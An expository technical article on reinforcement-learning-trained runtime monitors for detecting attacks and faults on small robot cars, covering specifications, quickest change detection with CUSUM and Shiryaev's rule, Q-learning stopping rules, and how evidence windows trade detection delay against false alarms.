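# Runtime monitors trained by reinforcement learning to detect anomalous robot behaviour over short and long horizons

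## What a robot monitor checks and how it can be wrong

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a robot during operation and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm or stops the robot. Engineers use monitors because it is rarely possible to prove in advance that a modern robot will behave well, particularly when a neural network controls it. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026), monitoring can handle complicated robots but gives weaker guarantees because it proves nothing beforehand, though it can halt the robot during an error so that a person can step in.

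Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more reward. For a monitor, the actions are "continue" and "stop". Choosing between them is difficult largely because robots go wrong at very different speeds. A hijacked steering command can drive a small car into a wall within a second, while a sensor that drifts a millimetre at a time may take minutes to cause the same damage. Researchers have tested few such monitors on physical robots, and much of the relevant evidence comes from simulations, drones, power grids and monitors trained in other ways.

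### The control loop and where attacks enter it

The F1TENTH, recently renamed RoboRacer, is a convenient example: a self-driving research car about a tenth the size of a real one. It carries a laser scanner that measures distances (LiDAR), cameras, an inertial measurement unit that senses acceleration and rotation, and an onboard computer, according to *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025). Its programs exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework. The scanner in *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH* (2022) sweeps 270 degrees in quarter-degree steps 40 times a second, measuring roughly 1,080 distances per sweep. The car in *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) receives inertial and motor-speed readings 50 times a second.

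Suppose the car's task is to follow a wall at a distance of one metre. The sensors supply the current distance, and the controller turns the error e(t), the gap between actual and desired distance, into a steering command u(t). A common choice is the PID controller:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. The constants K, or gains, set the strength of each response. The command then goes to the actuators, which on the car in *F1/10* (2019) are a drive motor and a small servo that turns the front wheels. The car moves, the distance changes, and the loop starts again. Larger machines use more complex versions of this loop. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find the same chain of perception, localization, planning and control in self-driving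 cars, ground robots and drones, though a drone may run its innermost loop 400 times a second to stay level.

An attacker can break into the loop at several points. *ROBOCOP* (Kaur, Celik and Voyles, 2024), a paper on a monitor for this same car, distinguishes attacks on sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor attack feeds false data to the controller. A controller attack alters the calculation; for example, multiplying the first gain by ten makes the car overcorrect and weave. An actuator attack replaces the command on its way to the wheels, so that the car drives faster or turns harder than the controller commanded. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks on timing, which can destabilise a machine by delaying messages even when every sensor value is correct. It also collects physical examples, including counterfeit satellite signals that pull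 drones off course and sound waves that make a gyroscope register motion that never happened.

Where an attack enters the system determines where a monitor can find a contradiction. Under an actuator attack, the car does not move as commanded, and a monitor can detect this as a residual, the difference between a sensor reading and the value a model of the robot predicts. Under a sensor attack, the controller responds sensibly to bad data. If the scanner reports one metre when the wall is 60 centimetres away, the steering command fits the reading, and only a second source, such as the wheel odometry, can reveal the error. Stealthy attacks are even harder to detect because, as Kaur and colleagues note, they keep the false value within the range that the system accepts.

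Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives the later stages of the chain and changes physical behaviour. They describe an attack that uses laser pulses to make a car detect a vehicle that is not there. Placing the false vehicle less than five metres ahead, close enough to trigger an emergency stop, is difficult against modern scanners. A moving false vehicle at medium range is more feasible. Over many frames, the tracking software accepts it as a real object, the prediction software projects that it will collide with the car, and the car brakes hard. A monitor that examined each frame separately would have little evidence of the attack.

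### Four kinds of specification

A monitor needs a standard of acceptable behaviour, and "consistent with its specification" can mean quite different things depending on what that standard is.

One option is a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities and gives them time limits. For example, a rule might require that the car always stay at least 0.3 metres from the wall between 0 and 60 seconds. Such a rule also has a robustness, which measures how strongly it is satisfied or violated. Here, the robustness is the smallest distance over the minute minus 0.3 metres. A closest approach of 0.42 metres gives a robustness of 0.12, and one of 0.25 metres gives −0.05, a violation.

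Temporal logic can express order, deadlines and recovery ("after any swerve, return to the line within two seconds"), but a deadline may force the monitor to wait. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) imagines criminals who divert a delivery robot into an alley by repeatedly moving cardboard boxes into its path, without touching its hardware or software. His proposed monitor checks whether the robot reaches its destination within a time T, which would catch the theft, but possibly only when T runs out. Without a time limit, no finite recording can violate the rule "eventually reaches its destination". Rules also need measurable quantities. Manganaris and colleagues observe that correct and complete specifications become harder to write as a system becomes harder to model, and robots in cluttered, partly hidden surroundings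 are especially hard to model.

A safety envelope is a set of states from which the robot can still avoid harm. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs v²/8 metres to stop from a speed v, so with an obstacle d metres ahead, a monitor can require B = v²/8 − d to stay below zero. At 3 metres per second and one metre from the obstacle, B is 0.125, so the car has left the envelope although it has not yet hit anything. This early warning is the main advantage of the approach. Engineers call B a barrier function if they can show that the robot, once inside the envelope, never leaves it. Reachability analysis finds a similar region by starting from the crash states and working backward to every state that could lead to them. The computation needed for the classic grid-based version grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Checking the envelope also reveals little about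 whether the robot is doing its task, since a car that never leaves its parking spot stays inside the envelope.

Labelled runs avoid the need for a formula. People mark recordings as good or bad, and a classifier learns to separate them. The classifier can capture judgements that nobody knows how to write down, such as whether a gripper is handling a cup clumsily, but it may fail on an attack unlike anything in the recordings. The remaining option uses no bad examples and compares the robot with a record of normal runs. It can flag an attack that nobody anticipated, but because it measures unfamiliarity, it can also flag something like a wet floor. It may also miss a slow drift that stays close to normal at every moment.

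Only the temporal-logic rule and the safety envelope can define a violation independently of training data. Two engineers with the same rule and an accurate recording of the car's motion will reach the same verdict, whatever runs the monitor learned from. If violations are defined by labelled runs, a new case has no right answer until somebody labels it. If they are defined by closeness to normal behaviour, adding fifty wet-floor recordings to the normal set turns an anomaly into ordinary behaviour, although the car did the same thing. Rules and envelopes can also depend on data, since some researchers extract temporal-logic rules from recordings and others fit barrier functions with neural networks. Manganaris and colleagues warn that a learned barrier function may lack the property it is supposed to certify, because training enforces the conditions only on sampled trajectories.

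### Attacks, faults and harmless surprises

If the car pulls steadily to the left, an attacker may have added a bias to the steering command, the servo may be wearing out, or a student may have fitted new tyres. These causes differ physically and in intent, but they may produce much the same measurements.

*Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) distinguishes faults, which follow from the physics of the machine, from attacks, which an intelligent adversary injects to cause damage. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that attackers can design an intrusion to mimic a fault, and that a wrong diagnosis can lead operators to the wrong remedy. For example, replacing a servo does not help if the problem is malicious code. Most detectors of sensor attacks cannot tell an attack from a faulty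 measurement, according to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020). That paper cites one method that allows for brief faults, such as a satellite receiver giving bad positions inside a tunnel, but the method assumes that several sensors measure the same quantity and does not account for an attacker who imitates a brief fault.

A monitor that only chooses between continuing and stopping often doesn't need to diagnose a problem before acting. A car heading for a wall should stop, whatever the cause. Unexpected but harmless behaviour is harder to handle, because the car doesn't need to stop. If the new tyres make the car drive five centimetres closer to the wall, it still meets a rule requiring 30 centimetres of clearance, but a comparison with last week's runs may well raise an alarm.

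### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the robot is behaving acceptably. A missed attack is an attack for which the monitor raises no alarm before a stated deadline. The deadline matters because an alarm after the crash is too late to prevent it. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 runs. We assume for now that the car behaved acceptably in all 900 runs without an attack.

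| | Alarm | No alarm, or too late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Runs without an attack | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that set off an alarm, 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 93.5 per cent, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 90 per cent. Precision would fall if attacks were rarer. A monitor that gives 40 verdicts a second also has many chances to make a mistake in each run.

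These figures can change depending on whether the tester counts faults as unacceptable behaviour. If 10 of the 45 false alarms came from cars with a dangerously loose servo, a tester who counts faults would record 90 correct alarms and a precision of 72 per cent, while precision would remain 64 per cent for a tester interested only in attacks.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack or fault to the alarm. Testers can calculate it only for cases the monitor eventually catches, so an average delay can look short because the monitor missed all the slow attacks. Readers therefore need the recall as well to interpret the average delay.

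Many monitors output a risk and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. In the leading example of *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), an aircraft comes in to land while vehicles cross the runway. The risk is the probability that the aircraft and the vehicles will come closer than a specified minimum distance within a fixed number of steps. The monitor receives only noisy camera estimates of the vehicles' positions, so even a monitor that has the exact probabilities will make mistakes.

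Their method learns these probabilities from simulated runs as a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states the monitor cannot observe directly. They replace each transition probability with an interval and have the monitor report the highest risk the intervals allow, so the estimate is higher when data are scarce. In a benchmark with two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. On nearly all the benchmarks that the paper reports in full, the interval monitors also missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every threshold and raised only modestly more false alarms. The exception was a snakes-and-ladders game in which the learner lacked some relevant variables.

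The method requires the designer to know which states exist and which transitions are possible. On the largest airport models, with more than 10,000 states, every learning method produced estimates far from the ideal. In the paper's timed example, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds on a server processor, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for a simple regression. The little car's scanner delivers a new sweep every 25 milliseconds. Skurka and colleagues found their monitors clearly better than two "model-free" alternatives, which learn from data without modelling the system. However, the comparison provides little evidence about monitors trained by reinforcement learning, because neither alternative used it and one assumed that the system behaves deterministically.

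### Reinforcement learning with two actions

A monitor trained by reinforcement learning can learn when to continue and when to stop without explicitly estimating risk. At each step it receives a state s, which for the car can include the sensor readings, the steering and speed commands and the controller's error. It takes an action a, "continue" or "stop", and during training it receives a reward r. Kaur and colleagues built their RoboCop monitor around these two actions.

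A designer might penalise the monitor for every unnecessary stop and much more heavily for every crash, but a program can apply those penalties only if a rule, an envelope, a set of labels or a record of normal runs determines which stops were unnecessary. Any weakness in that specification therefore carries over to the reinforcement learning.

Since the cost of a bad decision often arrives later, the monitor learns a Q-value, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after each step, where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction:

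$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which combines the reward just received with the best value available in the next state. The run ends after "stop", so the next-state term drops out.

In an invented example, the car is drifting towards the wall, and the current values are −20 for "continue" and −25 for "stop". Stopping has a negative value because somebody must then restart the car. The monitor chooses the action with the higher value, so it continues. Nothing happens immediately, so r is 0, but in the next state the car is so close to the wall that the better action is worth only −40. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.5, the estimate based on this next state is 0.95 × (−40) = −38, and the value of "continue" moves halfway towards it, from −20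 to −29. That is below −25, so the monitor will stop the next time it reaches the earlier state. Over many runs, the penalty for a crash spreads backward in this way, one step at a time, to the states where stopping would still have helped.

The discount factor γ determines how much weight a future crash has in the monitor's current decision. At 40 decisions a second, a crash one second away keeps about 13 per cent of its weight if γ is 0.95, and 67 per cent if γ is 0.99. γ therefore sets the monitor's look-ahead horizon, which is how far into the future its training objective counts consequences. This horizon is separate from the evidence window, the stretch of past observations that the monitor uses for one decision. A monitor with a long look-ahead horizon that sees only the latest scanner sweep may give a distant crash the right weight and still be unable to detect that the readings have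 been drifting sideways for a minute.

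## The theory of when to raise an alarm

After a slightly unusual reading, a monitor can stop the robot at once or wait for another reading. Stopping risks a false alarm, but waiting gives a possible attack more time to do damage. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this choice. It grew out of factory quality control, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012). Its founders wanted methods that were easy to use and worked well, and researchers only later proved that some of them were optimal.

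In the standard problem, readings X₁, X₂, X₃, … arrive one at a time. They follow a probability distribution f₀ before some unknown step ν, and a different distribution, f₁, from step ν onward. On the small wall-following car, each reading could be the residual for the distance to the wall. Then f₀ would describe its ordinary noise, and ν would be the step at which an attack begins. The monitor raises the alarm at a step τ, called the stopping time. The decision to stop at step n may depend only on the readings up to n, and the monitor cannot withdraw an alarm later.

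In this theory, a false alarm is any alarm before ν. An alarm about a harmless change, such as new tyres, therefore counts as correct unless the engineer has included that change in f₀.

### The price of a false alarm and the price of delay

The monitor's task is to choose τ so as to minimise

$$J(\tau) = P(\tau < \nu) + c\,E\left[(\tau-\nu)^+\right]$$

P(τ < ν) is the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before the attack. (τ − ν)⁺ is the number of steps from the attack to the alarm, or zero if the alarm came first, and E averages it over many runs. The constant c is the weight given to each step of delay. If c is 0.01, one extra step of average delay counts as much as a rise of one percentage point in the probability of a false alarm.

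Suppose a sensitive setting gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of runs and an average delay of 8 steps, while a cautious setting gives 1 per cent and 20 steps. Let c be the penalty for each step of delay, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm. At c = 0.01, the sensitive setting is better, with an average penalty of 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 against 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 for the cautious one. At c = 0.001, the cautious setting is better, with 0.03 against 0.108. The two are equal at c = 0.0075. An operator who has to walk across a warehouse to restart a robot after every false stop would want a small c, while the owner of a car that can reach a wall within a second would want a large one.

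The formula penalises every step of delay equally, but a real car may be unharmed for the first ten steps of an attack and hit the wall on the eleventh. The formula also has no separate term for missed attacks, because a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise an alarm. An engineer who needs an alarm within a fixed time has to check separately how often the delay exceeds that limit.

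If ν is random and a pending attack has the same chance of beginning at each step, the best rule depends only on p, the probability, given all the readings so far, that the attack has already begun. The expected penalty for stopping now is 1 − p, the chance that the alarm is false. Waiting one step adds an expected delay penalty of c × p but brings another reading. As p rises, the penalty for stopping falls and the penalty for waiting grows, and the mathematician Albert Shiryaev showed that the monitor should stop as soon as p passes a fixed threshold.

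Shiryaev's rule depends on how often attacks begin, which nobody knows for a research car. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Gary Lorden's alternative, which treats ν as fixed but unknown. Without a distribution for ν, the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning, so Lorden sets a minimum for the average time between false alarms. Subject to that limit, he minimises the worst-case delay, which assumes that the attack starts at the worst moment and follows the most misleading readings. At 40 readings a second, one false alarm an hour is one in every 144,000 readings.

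### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The simplest detector, the Shewhart chart, compares each new reading with a limit and then forgets it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that it is the best method for catching a change at the very moment it happens. It performs badly on small changes because it throws past readings away. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of the evidence:

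$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\}, \qquad \ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) is positive if the reading is more typical of an attack and negative if it is more typical of normal operation. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b.

As an invented example, suppose the car's residual, measured in units of its normal standard deviation, averages 0 in normal operation and 1 under attack, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise in both cases. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. The threshold is 3, and the attack starts at the fourth reading.

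| Reading | x | Evidence, x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 (attack starts) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.4, alarm |

The delay is two steps, or 50 milliseconds on the car. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 2 would have missed the attack so far, since no single reading reached 2. The second reading was high by chance, and the third cancelled its effect on the sum. Normal readings lower the sum by 0.5 on average. Without the reset to zero, a thousand of them would leave it near −500, and it would take about a thousand readings under attack to bring it back to zero.

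A threshold of 3 is far too low for real use. By Lorden's result, as given in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a threshold equal to the natural logarithm of γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. A threshold of 3 guarantees only about 20 readings, or half a second. Guaranteeing an average of at least an hour takes a threshold of about 11.9.

Xie and colleagues also give a lower limit on the delay. When false alarms are rare, no detector can have an average delay much below log(T)/D, where T is the average time between false alarms, counted in readings, and D is the average evidence that one reading supplies during an attack. For a Gaussian shift of m standard deviations, D is m²/2. With one false alarm an hour, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 24 readings, or 0.6 seconds, to detect. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about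 2,400 readings, or a minute. Cutting false alarms to one in ten hours adds about 5 readings to the delay for the large shift and about 460 for the small one. These figures are approximations, and individual runs vary widely. In one sequence that Xie and colleagues simulated with a shift of 0.1, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change after 60 readings. Lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112, long before the change at reading 500.

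George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion if the readings are independent and the engineer knows both f₀ and f₁. For dependent readings, Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that, under some regularity conditions, a version of CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Dependence matters on a robot because successive scanner sweeps measure nearly the same wall. CUSUM does not exactly minimise the cost J defined above, but Cooper and Meyn (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* that it comes close when false alarms are heavily penalised and attacks usually start late.

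Knowing f₁ is the hardest requirement, because it means knowing what the attack will do to the readings. Suppose the attacker in the example above shifts the residual by only 0.4. The average evidence per reading is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so W tends to fall back to zero during the attack, and any alarm is due to chance. Designing the test for a shift of 0.4 fixes this, because the evidence becomes 0.4x − 0.08, which averages +0.08 under the weak attack. But at one false alarm an hour, the redesigned test needs about 37 readings to detect the original shift of 1, compared with 24 for the original test.

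### Why one reading is not enough

The version of Q-learning introduced earlier chooses an action from the current state. If that state is only the latest reading, the monitor cannot follow Shiryaev's rule. A residual of 1.3, for example, is about 2.2 times as likely under attack as in normal operation. This reading would raise a prior belief of 2 per cent that an attack is under way to about 4 per cent, and a prior belief of 60 per cent to 77 per cent. With an alarm threshold of 70 per cent, the monitor should continue in the first case and raise an alarm in the second.

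Engineers call this a partially observed Markov decision process. The true state changes with fixed probabilities and includes something the sensors do not report, here whether an attack has begun. The decision maker receives only readings that depend on that state, so to act well it needs the belief p or some other summary of the history.

An attacker can make a sensor's readings uninformative about the attack, however much of that sensor's history the detector uses. Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, consider a system that predicts each sensor reading with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model of the motion with earlier readings. A common detector adds up the squared residuals, the differences between actual and predicted readings, over a window and compares the sum with a threshold. If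 an attacker flips the sign of every residual from a single sensor, the residuals keep the same distribution, so the detector is no more likely to react than before. According to earlier work that Gupta and colleagues cite, this attack also does the most damage to the position estimate of any in its class.

Gupta and colleagues therefore assume that some sensors are safe from the attacker. Flipping the signs of the others changes the relation between the two groups, and the monitor can use that change to form a belief about whether an attack has begun. The best rule is again a threshold on the belief, but it takes much more computation than in Shiryaev's case. After the attack begins, each residual depends on previous ones, so the state has to include past residuals as well as the belief, and the best threshold changes over time. Gupta and colleagues propose a simpler version with a constant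 threshold, tuned by simulation, and report that it clearly outperformed competing detectors. But to calculate the belief, the monitor must know the transformation that the attacker applies, or at least have a list of possible ones.

### Learning the rule from simulated attacks

Q-learning can find a stopping rule without being given f₁ or calculating the belief. It trains over many runs, or episodes, as before, but the state is now a summary of the readings so far and the Q-values are costs to minimise. Cooper and Meyn, at the University of Florida, worked out how to do this in the 2024 paper and in a longer one, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (Cooper and Meyn, 2025).

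Cooper and Meyn call the summary a "surrogate information state". It could be the last few readings or the residuals of a Kalman filter, which an earlier power-grid detector used. They mostly use the CUSUM total W, which compresses the whole history into one number. The detector then stops at any value of W where the learned cost of continuing is at least as high as the learned cost of stopping.

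The 2024 paper starts from the usual cost, the average delay plus κ times the probability of a false alarm. This is J divided by c, with κ = 1/c, so both formulas rank monitors in the same order. But for their learning algorithms, Cooper and Meyn replace the probability of a false alarm with "eagerness", the average number of steps by which the alarm comes too early. With κ = 27, an alarm 20 steps before the attack costs 27 × 20 = 540, and one a single step early costs 27. Under the usual cost, both would be 27. Their version suits a machine that shows wear before it fails, because a slightly early alarm does little harm. It suits a robot less well if somebody has to restart it after every unnecessary stop. A low cost in their experiments also does not imply a low rate of false alarms.

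The learner must receive these penalties during training, so the training program must know when each attack began. In practice this requires simulated attacks, and the main algorithm in the 2025 paper explicitly assumes computer-generated data. The monitor therefore still depends on somebody's assumptions about attacks, but they are now in the simulator, where it is easier to include complicated behaviour than in a formula. An attack that the simulator never produces has no effect on the learned values.

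#### Stability

Q-learning updates estimates using other estimates, and the errors can grow without limit. The 2024 paper proves that the errors stay bounded if the learner sometimes explores, or acts at random, during training, but does so rarely enough. It also proves that the equations for the final values have at least one solution, but leaves open whether the learner reaches one. In the experiments, ordinary Q-learning was stable only when the exploration rate was at most one in 10,000. A variant called Zap Q-learning, which rescales each correction using an estimate of how the parameters affect one another, worked at a rate of one in ten. Zap mostly found solutions at which ordinary Q-learning could never have settled.

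The 2025 paper proves convergence under the further condition that the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, with no feature serving both actions. Cooper and Meyn call such a set of features separable. With separable features, the learner can estimate the cost of stopping directly from the data, without relying on its other estimates, because nothing follows "stop". Once that estimate has converged, an older proof covers the cost of continuing. The result holds even without a discount factor, which matters here because J gives late steps of delay the same weight as early ones.

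They also show that the estimates can diverge without this condition. In their counterexample, the features for "stop" are a scaled-up copy of those for "continue". The problem has exactly one correct solution, but on average the updates move the estimates further and further from it. Many practical monitors estimate Q-values with a neural network, which is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so the proof does not cover them. These monitors may still be stable, but their designers have to establish that by experiment.

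The 2024 paper also tried an actor-critic method, which adjusts the stopping rule directly in the direction it estimates will lower the cost. The method's theory was nearly complete, with convergence to at least a local optimum. But the estimated directions varied so much between episodes that training would have taken an enormous number of episodes.

#### Performance against CUSUM

Cooper and Meyn tested Q-learning on a simulated Gaussian signal whose average rises by half a standard deviation. In the main experiments, the change came after about 50 steps on average. They compared the learned rule with CUSUM at its best threshold, found by long simulations. To test the effect of wrong assumptions about the signal, they also built W from the Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which make extreme readings more likely than a Gaussian does.

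In the 2024 paper, the learned rule's cost was within 5 per cent of the best CUSUM's whenever κ was at least 27. In the 2025 paper, it was within 3 per cent for all three versions of W. The learned thresholds varied a lot between training runs, but this mattered little because the cost hardly changes near the best threshold.

Q-learning could not have beaten the best CUSUM here, because almost every rule learned from W alone amounts to a threshold on W, and the comparison already uses the best threshold. A detector within 3 per cent of the best CUSUM can still be poor. With the Laplace or Cauchy version of W, the best CUSUM performed poorly, and Q-learning matched it closely. Q-learning did find a nearly optimal threshold without a search, which is somewhat useful because the theoretical formula for the best threshold was off by a large, nearly constant amount. But an engineer with the same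 simulator could also try fifty thresholds and keep the best one.

Two other results are more encouraging. When Cooper and Meyn changed the distribution of the attack's starting time so that most attacks came early, Q-learning beat Shiryaev's test, which had been designed for the original distribution. They also gave the learner both the Laplace and Cauchy totals at once. For κ of 3 or more, the learned rule did better than the best threshold on either total alone. A rule that uses both totals can have a curved boundary, so it can raise an alarm for combinations of evidence that neither threshold would catch. This is the strongest result in the two papers for a designer who does not know what an attack looks like, although both totals were still calculated using the correct rise of half a standard deviation.

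Q-learning also came close to the best CUSUM, though less closely than before, on a signal in which the change affected only how strongly each reading depended on the previous one. All of these tests used simulated signals whose normal behaviour was independent of the attack's starting time, whereas an attacker may well wait until a robot reaches a sharp corner. Cooper and Meyn acknowledge that engineers often understand normal behaviour well but cannot expect to know everything about behaviour after the change, and they suggest reconsidering the summary statistic for such cases. Statisticians are also working on this problem without reinforcement learning, for example in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026).

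### When the task is only classification

Some detectors described as reinforcement learning do not face a stopping problem. *RLAD* (Wu and Ortiz, 2021) trains a detector for time series such as website traffic. The detector takes 25 consecutive values, labels the last one normal or anomalous, and moves on to the next window. The reward is +5 for catching an anomaly, +1 for correctly labelling a normal point, −5 for missing an anomaly and −1 for a false alarm. *DRTA* (Golchin, Rekabdar and Liu, 2025) uses the same rewards and a similar design.

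In both systems, the next window is the same whatever label the detector chooses. The Q-value of a label is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next window, and that second part is equal for both labels. It therefore cancels when the detector compares them:

$$Q(s,\text{anomalous}) - Q(s,\text{normal}) = r(s,\text{anomalous}) - r(s,\text{normal})$$

where r is the expected immediate reward. If the probability of an anomaly is p, the label "anomalous" earns 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 on average, and "normal" earns 1 − 6p. The detector should choose "anomalous" whenever p is above one sixth. An ordinary classifier that estimates p and uses one sixth as its threshold would make the same decisions. This is cost-sensitive classification, in which some mistakes cost more than others but no decision affects the next one. It is close to what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a contextual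 bandit, a problem in which actions affect the reward but not the outside world.

The discount factor does not change the best decision, but a high one can make learning harder. Wu and Ortiz use 0.8 on one dataset and 0.98 on another. On mostly normal data, a good detector earns about one point per step, so with a discount factor of 0.98 both Q-values include a shared future value of about 49. The network has to learn that value accurately enough to preserve a difference of about 2 between the labels, whereas a classifier would learn the difference directly.

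Golchin and colleagues add a bonus based on how poorly a second network, trained on normal data, reconstructs the window. They intend it to guide the detector towards unusual windows. But as defined, the bonus depends on the window and not on the chosen label, so it also cancels and cannot change which label is best, though it may still affect training indirectly.

Both papers report good F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high. With labels for 10 per cent of the data in a benchmark of Yahoo traffic, RLAD reached an F1 of 0.797, while a competing method called Deep SAD reached 0.047. In Golchin and colleagues' table for the same benchmark, RLAD again has 0.797 but Deep SAD has 0.727. Most of RLAD's apparent lead therefore depends on how well Deep SAD was set up. DRTA is supposed to learn from labels, yet its F1 fell from 0.900 to 0.666 as the share of labelled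 data rose from 1 to 10 per cent, because its recall dropped from 0.9 to 0.5.

Neither paper compares its detector with the same network trained as an ordinary classifier on the same labels and with the same penalties for errors. Only that comparison could show whether reinforcement learning helped. In both systems, a person also labels the windows with the least certain predictions. This probably explains part of why the systems need few labels, and an ordinary classifier can use the same method.

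### When the decision is truly sequential

If an alarm stops the robot, the run ends and the monitor gets no more readings. Waiting then has a value that a label on a single window cannot express. Suppose the belief that there is an attack is 90 per cent, c is 0.01, and the next reading will show whether the attack is real. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.10. Waiting has an expected loss of about 0.009, because the monitor will then stop the robot only if the attack is real. If every "anomalous" label from RLAD stopped the car, the car would stop even at a belief just above one sixth, when the alarm had roughly a five in six chance of being false.

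Supervised learning can still compete with reinforcement learning here. In Shiryaev's setting, the best rule is a threshold on the belief. An engineer can train a classifier to estimate that belief from the history, using runs labelled with the time of attack, and then tune the threshold to minimise J. Because stopping doesn't change the earlier readings, a program can calculate the penalty for stopping at any step if the recording continues past the attack and the attack's starting time is known. The engineer can therefore compare thousands of rules on the same recordings without trial and error. Reinforcement learning may still be convenient if the right threshold varies with the situation, such as when the car is close to a wall, but it has to beat this simpler method to justify its instability and training time.

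The argument for reinforcement learning is much stronger when the monitor's actions change what happens next. In *Anomaly Detection Under Controlled Sensing Using Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the detector watches several processes, chooses which to measure, and incurs a penalty for each measurement. Its choice determines what evidence it will have at the next step, so it has to weigh the penalty against the information it might gain. In simulations, the trained detector adapted to links between the processes without being given them in advance.

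A similar problem arises if a robot monitor can slow the car, switch to a backup controller or turn the scanner towards a suspicious wall. Each action changes the car's path and therefore its later readings. A recording made at full speed can't show what the scanner would have measured if the monitor had slowed the car ten steps earlier, so the designer needs a simulator or a real car on which the monitor can try these actions.

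## What short and long horizons cost

"Horizon" can refer to several lengths of time, including the evidence window, which covers the past, the look-ahead horizon, which covers the future, and the time an anomaly takes to develop, which the designer does not choose. A monitor can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, risk in long tasks tends to build up gradually and often looks ambiguous at any one moment until the robot is far off course.

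Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, built a system with a long look-ahead horizon and a very short evidence window. Their wheeled robot followed the walls of a two-metre pen while a laptop learned to predict its sensor readings up to eight seconds ahead, using only the current readings. After two and a half hours, the prediction for a light sensor rose before the robot reached a lamp and fell before the light faded. The current readings contained enough information to predict these changes, but they would reveal much less about a slow drift. By contrast, an average of the last hundred residuals covers a long stretch of the past but counts no future consequences.

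### What a longer window gains and loses

As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor receives 20 residuals a second, with independent Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer accepts a false alarm on one reading in 10,000, or about one every eight minutes, which puts the threshold at 3.72. An attack that shifts the residual by 5 sets off the alarm on the first reading about 90 per cent of the time. An attack that shifts it by 0.5 sets off the alarm on only about one reading in 1,560, so detection takes about 78 seconds on average.

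Averaging the latest 100 readings divides the noise by ten and lowers the threshold to 0.372. Once the window is full of attacked readings, after five seconds, the monitor detects the small shift about 90 per cent of the time. But the normal readings still in the window dilute the large shift. The first attacked reading raises the average by 0.05, and the average needs seven or eight attacked readings, or about 0.4 seconds, to reach the threshold. A car moving at 3 metres per second travels 1.2 metres in that time.

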